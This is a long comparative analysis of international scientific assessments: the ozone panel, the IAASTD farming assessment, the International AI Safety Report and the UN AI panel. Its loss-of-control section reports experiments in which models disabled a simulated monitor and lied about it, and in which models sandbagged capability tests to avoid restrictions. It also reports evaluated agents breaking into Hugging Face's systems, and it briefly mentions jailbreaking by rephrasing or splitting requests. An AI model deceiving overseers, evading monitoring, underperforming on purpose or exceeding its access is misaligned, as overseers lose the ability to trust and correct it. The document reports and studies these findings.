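The Montreal Protocol has worked, though slowly. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The last full assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if policies stayed in place. The next one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

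The size of the ozone hole in a single year shows little about the trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres in its peak season. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

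The treaty still has a gap that bears on how far to rely on industry's figures. It exempts chemicals used up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that very little would escape. The 2022 assessment found that emissions from these uses were larger than expected. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, September 2026) described new research finding that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Scientists noticed the problem because they can measure the gases in the air without anyone's permission. They detected illegal production of a banned CFC the same way in 2018, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

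### An assessment of farming

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) began with a 2001 request from companies, which wanted the World Bank to take a clear position on controversial technologies, especially genetically modified (GM) crops. Campaign groups joined in 2002 because they feared that biotechnology companies would otherwise dominate the process and get an uncritical endorsement. A World Bank vice-president promised them that they could walk away if the process was not open and inclusive. This history comes from *Independent Evaluation of IAASTD* (Elliott, Trigo and colleagues, 2009), a review for the World Bank.

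As more people joined, ten consultations in 2003 widened the subject from science and technology to all kinds of knowledge, including what farmers have learned over generations. The plan that governments endorsed in Nairobi in 2004 was to establish how this knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty, improve health and livelihoods, and make development fair and sustainable. Authors would cover the past 50 years and the next 50. They could use evidence that had not been peer reviewed, since little traditional knowledge has been.

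About 400 authors wrote one global report and five regional ones, mostly between 2005 and 2008. The budget was $11.4 million, and volunteers gave time and expenses worth another $5 million to $6 million. A bureau oversaw the work, with two co-chairs and 60 other members:

| Group | Seats on the bureau |
|---|---|
| Governments | 30 |
| International institutions | 8 |
| Private companies | 6 |
| Campaign and development groups | 6 |
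| Farmers' and producers' organisations | 6 |
| Consumer groups | 4 |

The companies included Syngenta, which sells seeds and pesticides, and the food company Unilever. Four members could reject a proposed author if they gave reasons, so either the companies or the campaigners could have blocked any name by acting together. But that gave them no control over what the approved authors wrote. Farmers were less well represented than the table suggests. Scoones (2009), in *The politics of global assessments*, drew on about 30 interviews and found that participants generally agreed that "real" farmers and their organisations had little part in the process.

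### The two disputes

The first big fight was over computer models. The organisers had hired modellers from the International Food Policy Research Institute to estimate how different policies would affect farming up to 2050. The modellers thought well-tested models would keep the assessment objective. Campaigners thought the models contained economic assumptions and left out the alternatives they cared about, and African authors complained that outsiders had imposed the scenarios on them. Reviewers also found technical faults, and the bureau dropped the work. Elliott and colleagues thought the bureau could have found a better approach among those the authors had already discussed. Without scenarios, readers could not easily tell how likely the report's preferred futures were or what it would take to reach them.

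GM crops caused a more serious split. Supporters and critics had both joined hoping to sway the verdict their way. The organisers tried to avoid a simple verdict by asking which mix of technologies would suit different places, but the argument returned in every draft. Supporters pointed to what the technology could do in future, and critics replied that evidence from the field was thin. Critics also objected to corporate control of seeds, an objection that better field trials could not have resolved.

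In late 2007 two Syngenta scientists resigned as authors, and the trade association CropLife International, which had helped pay for the assessment, withdrew. Adam (2008) reported in *The Guardian* that its members included Monsanto, BASF and Syngenta. CropLife said that the drafts did not reflect its members' views. Deborah Keith of Syngenta wrote in *New Scientist* that "social science seems to have taken the place of scientific analysis". Watson replied that the companies had left before anyone had agreed on a final text and that he would have discussed any evidence of bias. Global Agriculture's *How the Science Media Failed the IAASTD* takes the hostile view that they left publicly to discredit a report they could not control.

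The companies had a point about at least one factual question, whether genetically modified (GM) crops harm health. The summary for sub-Saharan Africa, as Scoones quotes it, referred to "evidence of negative health impacts" in its passage on genetic engineering. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that decades of studies have since converged on the view that approved GM products pose no greater health risk than conventional crops, and that the debate has moved on to ethics, economics and governance. If the assessment had separated the health question from the question of who should own seeds, it might have answered the health question sooner, and the companies would have had a weaker excuse for leaving.

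Elliott and colleagues blame the collapse partly on management. Watson deliberately let authors settle their own disputes, and the assessment used methods that had worked for the climate panel, such as peer review and side meetings. These failed when the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Nobody seems to have asked the bureau to mediate before CropLife left, and it was unclear who had the authority to do so. The evaluators recommended a code of conduct, a procedure for resolving conflicts and professional facilitators. These measures would probably have kept small quarrels from growing, but they would not have given Syngenta a reason to endorse a report that favoured using less of its products.

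### Approval and later influence

Governments negotiated the summaries line by line in Johannesburg in April 2008, and 57 approved them. Australia, Canada and the United States did not. They praised the assessment as an important contribution but objected to particular findings as unbalanced, so Velasco and colleagues overstate a little when they write that the three rejected it. The US government complained about the treatment of new technologies, including biotechnology. Approval was also a limited commitment, because several governments declared that it would not affect their positions in international negotiations.

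Readers then had trouble getting the assessment. The full reports came out nine months later, the printed global volume cost $95, and the publisher's terms kept electronic copies offline for another six months. In the meantime, campaigners promoted the passages they liked. The evaluators surveyed 130 agricultural officials in 16 African countries by text message, and 58 knew of the assessment as well as the World Bank's and the climate panel's reports.

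Its long-term influence is hard to trace. Watson and his colleagues presented the findings at UN meetings on food and the environment, and the planners of the biodiversity panel studied how the assessment had worked. The reports favoured agroecology, which adapts farming to natural processes. Agroecology has since gained support at the UN, whose food agency held its first international symposium on the subject in 2014, but many others were promoting it too. Governments never commissioned a second assessment. The first led to nothing comparable to the dates for ending CFCs, partly because governments had no treaty through which to act on its findings.

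### Why they ended differently

The technology panel's questions were much narrower. An engineer who thought the treaty went too far could still report honestly whether a new solvent cleaned a circuit board. The agricultural assessment had to set out what kind of farming the world should want, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed on every crop yield. Ozone politics also involved values, such as how much poor countries should pay for a problem that rich ones had caused, but governments negotiated those questions themselves.

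Substitutes mattered just as much. CFC producers could sell HFCs, and most users needed only a replacement that worked. A company whose future depended on GM seeds could not replace that income by selling agroecology, which depends more on knowledge than on products. Fewer parties had to change in the ozone case, too. About twenty chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, while the world has more than 500 million farms. But a few companies also dominated the GM seed business, so having few producers does not guarantee cooperation.

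Frontier AI has features of both:

| | Ozone technology panel | Agricultural assessment | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can this use do without this chemical? | How should the world farm? | Ranges from testing a safeguard to how fast to develop |
| Substitutes | Often available and profitable | Few that companies could sell | Some for unsafe practices, none for the most capable models |
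| Producers | About twenty | A few seed companies, over 500 million farms | A handful |
| Main disagreement | Facts | Values, and what counts as evidence | Both |
| Outside check | Measurements of the air | Field trials and farm surveys | Depends partly on model access |
| Binding limits | Agreed before the panel began | None | No global limit |

Velasco and colleagues compare the UN's AI panel with earlier bodies and argue that it must use private-sector expertise and manage the resulting conflicts of interest. They say earlier panels that dealt mainly with academic or public science have not fully faced this problem. The ozone technology panel has faced it for more than 35 years, so its rules on disclosure and minority views are a better starting point than the climate panel's. They cite the agricultural assessment as a warning that a rigorous process can still fail when economic interests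 diverge.

AI resembles the ozone case in the small number of companies involved and in some of the technical questions. Engineers from rival companies could judge whether a particular safeguard withstands a given attack and what it costs to run. If one developer called a precaution impractical and another already used it, the panel would find out quickly. The companies would be less frank about whether to slow frontier development, because no substitute product would make up for the lost sales. The UN's AI panel, which includes some company employees, covers opportunities and social effects as well as risks, so its remit is closer in breadth to that of the agricultural assessment.

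The timing is harder to copy. Engineers joined the ozone panel when their employers already had to cut CFCs, so the companies had an interest in finding out how. AI companies face rules in some places but no common limit on what they build. An employee who tells a panel today that a strict safeguard is feasible may prompt a regulation that the employer could otherwise avoid.

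## The International AI Safety Report

The ozone and agricultural assessments gave company staff seats among the experts or on the governing board. The *International AI Safety Report* gives both companies and governments a less direct role. They can comment on drafts, but the chair, the scientist Yoshua Bengio, decides the final text. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research behind modern AI. He has also warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so anyone who doubts that warning has reason to ask how much power the chair holds.

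### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to support an independent, international report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The project started out as the "State of Science" report and changed its name twice. There have been three main publications, each timed for the next AI summit:

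| | Interim report | First full report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| Summit | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Countries with an adviser | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Companies that reviewed drafts | None | 14 | 18 |
| Pages before the conclusion | 82 | 213 | 145 |

The first full report was partly out of date when it appeared. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front telling readers that AI had become more capable since the writing ended. He wrote that o3 had done well on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

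The team then tried shorter updates between editions. The first, a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second came out on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full report replaced both updates ten weeks later.

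No third edition or further update seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The second edition used evidence published before December 2025, which is now at least a year old. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. The newest models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. That figure uses a laxer standard, success half the time, but this difference is much too small to explain the gap.

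### Who writes it and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. They let the chair choose the writers and give the chair final authority over the report's scope and content, including the wording. The UK government said the principles behind these rules were inspired by the climate panel, among others, but the climate panel's chair has far less power because governments there approve both the outline and the summary.

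More than 30 people wrote the second edition under lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Specialists outside the team read early drafts. A combined draft then went to three sets of reviewers: the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society.

Governments take part through the advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists one panel nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The report is often described as the work of "over 30 countries", which is slightly wrong because the total of 32 includes the three organisations. Panel members gave only technical feedback on the second edition and did not endorse any policy.

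Because governments pick the panel members, some are not scientists. Italy chose a lawyer, and for a time in 2025 the US nominee was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. Several nominees come from business, including Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. This fit poorly with Bengio's (2024) statement in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he had excluded private-sector input from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest.

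Bengio soon let companies take part. In the same note he acknowledged that they had driven most recent progress in AI and also researched its risks, and he invited them and civil society to send evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft then reviewed drafts of both full reports, and OpenAI joined them for the second. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to review the first, was not listed as a reviewer of the second. Chinese researchers still contributed as writers and advisers, but no Chinese company checked what the second report said about China's open models, the strongest of any country's.

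About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the second edition. At least five of them, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI, had a member of staff on the writing team. Reviewers from these organisations could still catch mistakes, but they share an employer with some of the writers and often read the same work, so they probably miss some of the same things. The AI report's writers consider comments and use them "where appropriate", but the rules don't require them to answer every comment in writing, as the climate panel's rules do.

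Most of the secretariat's staff work at the UK's AI Security Institute. For the second edition, nine worked there and five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The secretariat organises the reviews, coordinates edits after the advisory panel has commented and advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers. At Bengio's insistence, the UK government agreed to the scientists' complete independence, and there is no sign that it broke the agreement. But the AI Security Institute also produces evidence that the report uses, such as the tests behind a chart of how well AI models could copy themselves to other computers.

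### When advisers disagree

The chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus with the panel. If that fails, the chair decides. Panel members then see a nearly final draft, and anyone who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix. No government can block a sentence or delay publication, which is a large part of why the interim report took only six months.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only member to use the appendix of the interim report, where he recorded two objections. He thought the tone was "excessively negative". The report stated that AI's future was not predetermined, but he thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook whatever anyone did. He feared this would make policymakers less likely to act on the report. He also wanted later editions to cover generative AI's effects on education, democracy and the supply of information, and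 the regulations that might limit the harm. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

The first full report seems to respond to the complaint about tone. Bengio and colleagues ended their key findings by stating that "AI does not happen to us" and warned that uncertainty about the future can lead to fatalism. Seoighe's request for breadth was less successful, at least in the long run, since the second edition covers fewer social issues than the first.

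Neither full report has a section for differing views. The advisers may have had no remaining objections, or settled for changes to the text. Readers cannot tell which, so it would help if each edition stated whether any panel member had asked for a note of dissent.

### What the second edition found

Bengio and colleagues sorted the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and found the strongest evidence for harms that are already happening. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, though nobody has good figures on how often. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers also use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This skill is equally useful for repairing programs and breaking into them, and Bengio and colleagues thought it was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain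 more.

Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and the total number of jobs. Other studies found fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while the number of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. The chapter on human autonomy, a new subject for the report, describes a clinical study in which, after several months of using AI, doctors became about 6% worse at spotting tumours without it.

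The International AI Safety Report found that no single safeguard was reliable. Attackers could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, so the report favoured layering several imperfect safeguards. It also drew attention to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

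### How the wording on loss of control changed

Loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, is among the report's most disputed subjects. Some experts think it could end in human extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has dismissed such fears as "complete B.S." Both full reports have a chapter on the question, so readers can see how the account changed over a year.

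| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | There is no clear path to regaining control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Current systems | Cannot undermine human control | Show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control |
| Expert opinion | Some find it implausible, some think it likely, and some give it a modest chance but worry about the severity | Some find it implausible, and others think it likely enough to merit attention, given the severity |
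| What it would take | The ability to undermine control, and use of that ability | The ability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity |
| Latest evidence | Modest advances | Better planning and better evasion of oversight, which make testing harder |

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts agreed AI systems at the time posed no "meaningful" risk of actively undermining control. A year later, they still judged that current systems lacked the abilities to pose such a risk, but they reported more early signs of those abilities. In laboratory experiments, some models that were told to achieve a goal at all costs switched off a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

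The report also included evidence on the other side. Models that tried such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to run copies of themselves.

The change in the summary of expert opinion is harder to explain. The 2025 report mentioned experts who considered loss of control likely to occur. The 2026 report included them in a larger group that thought it likely enough to deserve attention, a description that would fit someone who puts the chance at 2% as well as someone who puts it at 80%. The description of expert opinion therefore became milder even though the evidence had become more worrying. This may only reflect tighter editing, but a government official who compared the two summaries could easily conclude that experts had become less worried.

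Neither edition gives the number of experts who held each view on loss of control, a probability or a confidence rating. Some of the vagueness is fair, since nobody can calculate the chance of such an event from past cases. But the surveys of AI experts give at least a rough distribution of opinion, and the report could also have used the biodiversity panel's term "inconclusive", which applies when there is little firm evidence and little agreement. The 2026 edition came closer to explaining why experts disagree, attributing it to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

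Part of the chapter was out of date within months. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) analyses the breach. The UN panel, with Bengio as a co-chair, used nearly the same three conditions as the February report: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but a reader who relied on the February edition alone would think that researchers had seen such behaviour mainly in artificial tests.

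### Published evidence and a narrower scope

The writers work from published sources. The rules let them cite work that has not been peer reviewed if it is of high quality. An asterisk in the reference list marks work published by an AI company or written mostly by company staff. Other assessments could copy this simple device. In the 2026 chapter on loss of control, several of the most important experiments have an asterisk, so readers can see how much the chapter's argument depends on companies' research into their own models.

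Gaps in published evidence limit the report. The 2025 edition says it could not fully assess biological and chemical risks because much of the relevant research is classified. Company reviewers could point out errors from what they knew, but the writers had no procedure for using confidential data. Published tests also tend to involve old models. The February 2026 edition included the UK institute's chart on self-copying, which showed results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, then almost two years old, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, then about a year old.

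The report has never tried to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and the second edition is narrower still. It concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the earlier chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN's new panel would cover the broader questions. This division of labour resembles the one in the two-report proposal, except that the UN panel also reports every year. Readers mainly concerned with bias or privacy now have to look elsewhere for a review of the evidence.

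### Who takes part, and the American refusal

The 29 countries on the panel include only three from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three from Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). Membership is based on the British government's guest list for the Bletchley summit. China has had a nominee from the start, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while Russia has never had one. A July 2025 list of panel members showed that Australia and the Philippines had yet to name someone, but both were represented again by the time the second edition appeared.

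The same list included an American, so the Trump administration was still taking part six months into its term. By February 2026 the United States was no longer taking part, and Bengio confirmed that it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He responded that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Department of Commerce, where the American nominee had worked, did not explain the decision.

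It is therefore unclear whether the administration objected to anything in the text. It was leaving many international bodies at the time, which may be a sufficient explanation. On 20 February, the last day of the New Delhi summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The report reviews research and recommends no policies, so it is hardly governance, but the administration may not have cared about the distinction. The rules also allowed it to stay on the panel and ask for a note of dissent, as Ireland did.

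The refusal deprived the report of very little knowledge, because researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other American universities helped to write it and the leading American companies reviewed it. But the report lost political standing in the country that has most of the frontier companies and computing power. Officials elsewhere can still cite it as common ground with China, but no longer with the United States. The chair's authority protected the report in this case, since the same refusal could have stopped publication if the text had needed line-by-line approval.

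### Influence and criticism

The report's categories have spread more widely than any single finding. They appear in Chinese AI law and in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which academics advising California's governor published in June 2025. A few months later, the legislature referred to the academics' work in SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Part of this influence came through Rishi Bommasani, who was a writer on both reports.

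Other signs of use are weaker. Ministers from the countries hosting the summits, South Korea, France and India, have written forewords. The Australian government presents the second edition on its website and names the Australians who contributed (Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025)). The November paper *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the report next to the UN panel's. These signs show that people read the report and find it respectable, but not that a government or a company did anything differently because of it. No law depends on the report the way the Paris Agreement's rules depend on the climate panel's methods for counting emissions.

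Seoighe's note remains the clearest objection on record that the report is too alarmist. Bengio, the chair, wrote in the interim report that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him. His appointments partly support this and count against the suspicion that he is biased. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who think AI could end in catastrophe, but also Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it is a normal technology whose effects will arrive slowly. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group for both full reports.

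The case that the report has been too cautious is stronger. OpenAI's o3 surprised Bengio, and the report's account of loss of control needed correcting within the year. In both cases the report accurately described what researchers had published when the writing stopped. It understated matters because of the delay and because its writers were reluctant to go beyond existing studies, not because governments bargained over the text. More frequent updates would reduce the delay. Forecasts with stated probabilities would help the report go beyond existing studies, and the second edition started to do this by including forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute.

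### No permanent home

The UK agreed with the other participating countries to provide the secretariat only until they settled on a long-term international home. It initially announced Bengio's reappointment as chair for 2025 only, but he went on to lead the second edition. Although the report now has its own website, the British Crown still owned the text when that edition came out, and the secretariat was still in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

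This arrangement has worked well enough, but it depends on one government's money and one scientist's reputation. It could end quickly if a British government lost interest or Bengio stepped down, because the only procedure for choosing another chair is appointment by a host government. An international organisation could offer more permanence, but its member states would probably want a say in who succeeds Bengio, and perhaps in the text as well.

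## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* depends on the British government and the report's chair. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis, because the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, created it by resolution. An advisory body convened by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the panel in 2024. Governments agreed to it that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and then spent months negotiating the details. They adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

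### What the resolution settles

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

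Each year the panel must produce a summary report that is policy-relevant but not prescriptive. It can also write "thematic briefs" on single subjects when it sees a need. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting created by the same resolution. Its co-chairs can hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and those who join must keep their disclosures up to date.

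The panel is not allowed to deal with military AI. Its first report also treats the malicious use of biology and chemistry as outside the panel's mandate, to the extent that such use concerns the military domain.

The resolution provides no new money. The Secretary-General must find staff "within existing resources". Governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

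The panel's future is also uncertain. During the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, governments will review the Global Digital Compact, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, so governments may have only one full report to judge it by. Guterres, who championed the panel, is stepping down after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI.

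### What governments could not agree on

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel so they could guide its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final text is closer to the richer countries' position. Unlike the Oxford design, it gives governments no say over the panel's reports, although the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to the experts they nominate.

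Negotiators agreed more easily that the panel needed protection from technology companies, and they also wanted to protect it from the UN. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for a shrinking pool of donations and lobby governments to enlarge their mandates. Governments were therefore unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and asked for support from across the UN system. However, that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

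The negotiators also reduced the output formally required of the panel. A March 2025 draft called for "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report", as quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). The final resolution provides for assessments in one annual report, including any thematic briefs. The panel has nevertheless published a brief between annual reports.

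The resolution's largest omission is rules of procedure. It does not specify how the panel should select evidence, who should review its drafts, what happens when members disagree, or when a member with a conflict of interest should step aside. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member governments decides such matters. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague text, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write and administer the rules.

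This gives the scientists unusual freedom, but if a government accuses the panel of ignoring evidence, its members cannot defend themselves by saying they followed a procedure that the same government approved.

### The radiation committee

The UN already had a model for giving scientific advice without governments approving the text. The General Assembly founded the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was alarming the public. Each of its 31 member states appoints a scientist to represent it, usually with several advisers. The secretariat and outside experts prepare drafts, which the scientists in the national delegations examine at a yearly session in Vienna and settle among themselves.

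| | UN panel on AI | UNSCEAR | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Member states | Chair chooses writers, governments nominate advisers |
| Who reviews drafts | The resolution does not specify | National delegations of scientists | Advisers, companies and civil society |
| Who decides the text | The 40 members | The committee's scientists | The chair |
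| Permanence | General Assembly review from 2027 | Standing committee | Depends on a host government |

UNSCEAR estimates how much radiation people receive and how it affects them, but leaves recommendations to others. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body, uses its findings to recommend dose limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency bases safety standards on those limits. No similar bodies turn the AI panel's findings into recommendations or standards. Its report goes to a meeting where governments exchange views, so a finding about a weak safeguard, for example, has no obvious way to become a rule.

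The committee's careful review takes time. Its main assessment of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident came out in April 2014, three years later. The delay did little harm because the basic effects of radiation had not changed. An assessment of an AI system that took three years would be largely out of date when it was published.

### Forty members and a recorded vote

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places in the autumn of 2025. The Secretary-General's list had 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72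 member states did not record a vote.

The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty, calling the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The representative argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

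This part of the objection applies poorly to the panel, which cannot regulate anything. It applies somewhat better to the Global Dialogue, because the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. A government that opposes international rules might reasonably see that as a first step towards them. But the United States had let the resolution containing that instruction pass by consensus six months earlier.

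Supporters had different hopes for the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries and China, wanted frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain argued that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. China wanted the panel to treat building countries' AI capacity as a "core issue", while the European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that no country, company or field of research could see the full picture alone (Global Issues, *'The world is looking to you for clarity'*, 2026). He also argued that the panel would let all states take part on an equal footing, whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

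Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank, which the Russian state controls.

The limit on nationality ensures less variety than one might expect. Only two members are listed as Americans, but at least seven work mainly at American universities or companies, including the members listed under Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The panel therefore still has expertise from the United States despite the American objection. But colleagues at similar universities read much of the same research wherever they were born, so their errors are probably more correlated than one would expect from 37 nationalities.

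### The preliminary report

The members first met on 3 March 2026. They elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The UN had planned to present the first annual report in July, which left the panel about three months to write it. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, the panel called the report "preliminary" and promised its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to its press release (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

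The panel's report of 1 July warned mainly that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. The panel noted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Methods for checking whether AI systems are safe had not improved nearly as fast. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel concluded that, without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

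The United Nations report also covers subjects that the *International AI Safety Report* treats briefly or not at all. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but AI systems work well in only a small fraction of them. In one study, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment. The panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations needed to include them in AI systems, so the neglect is largely due to a lack of investment.

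The panel also reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands from preventable blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the people found to have the disease. The panel concludes that access to AI generally does little good where supporting services are missing.

Some of its inferences are weaker. It cites a study that found a 15% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and another that found almost no effect in Denmark. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the studies used different methods and examined different groups of workers, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with institutions.

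The panel was more cautious in its list of evidence gaps. It could not tell whether productivity gains on individual tasks would add up to faster growth across an economy, or how AI would affect employment. It also could not determine how much easier AI makes it for non-state groups to create a pandemic, although studies show that the expertise required is falling. It lacked standard measurements of AI's use of energy, water and minerals. It counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding laws, but found little evidence of how well they work. This last gap is especially a problem for a body that advises governments, because governments that accept a risk is serious need to know which measures reduce it.

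In places the report comes close to recommending policy. It states that companies need "legal incentives" to develop safer systems and that agentic AI, which acts with little human supervision, "demands action". It also calls a UN platform for talks between companies, scientists and governments "one promising option". A sceptic might point out that the UN would gain from this advice, but the panel did list rival venues, including the AI summits and China's annual AI conference.

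### What members agreed to

The panel describes its report as a "broad consensus". Its members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous"). They therefore endorsed the report's general picture without committing themselves to any particular sentence.

This arrangement helped 40 people finish a wide-ranging report in three months. But readers cannot tell how many of them accept the warning about loss of control. The report does not state how many members must agree before the panel adopts a finding, and it lacks standard confidence terms like those the climate and biodiversity panels use. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, writing for Tech Policy Press, objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreement it had a mandate to document. They asked it to publish its method, present competing views and state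 how strong the evidence is for each.

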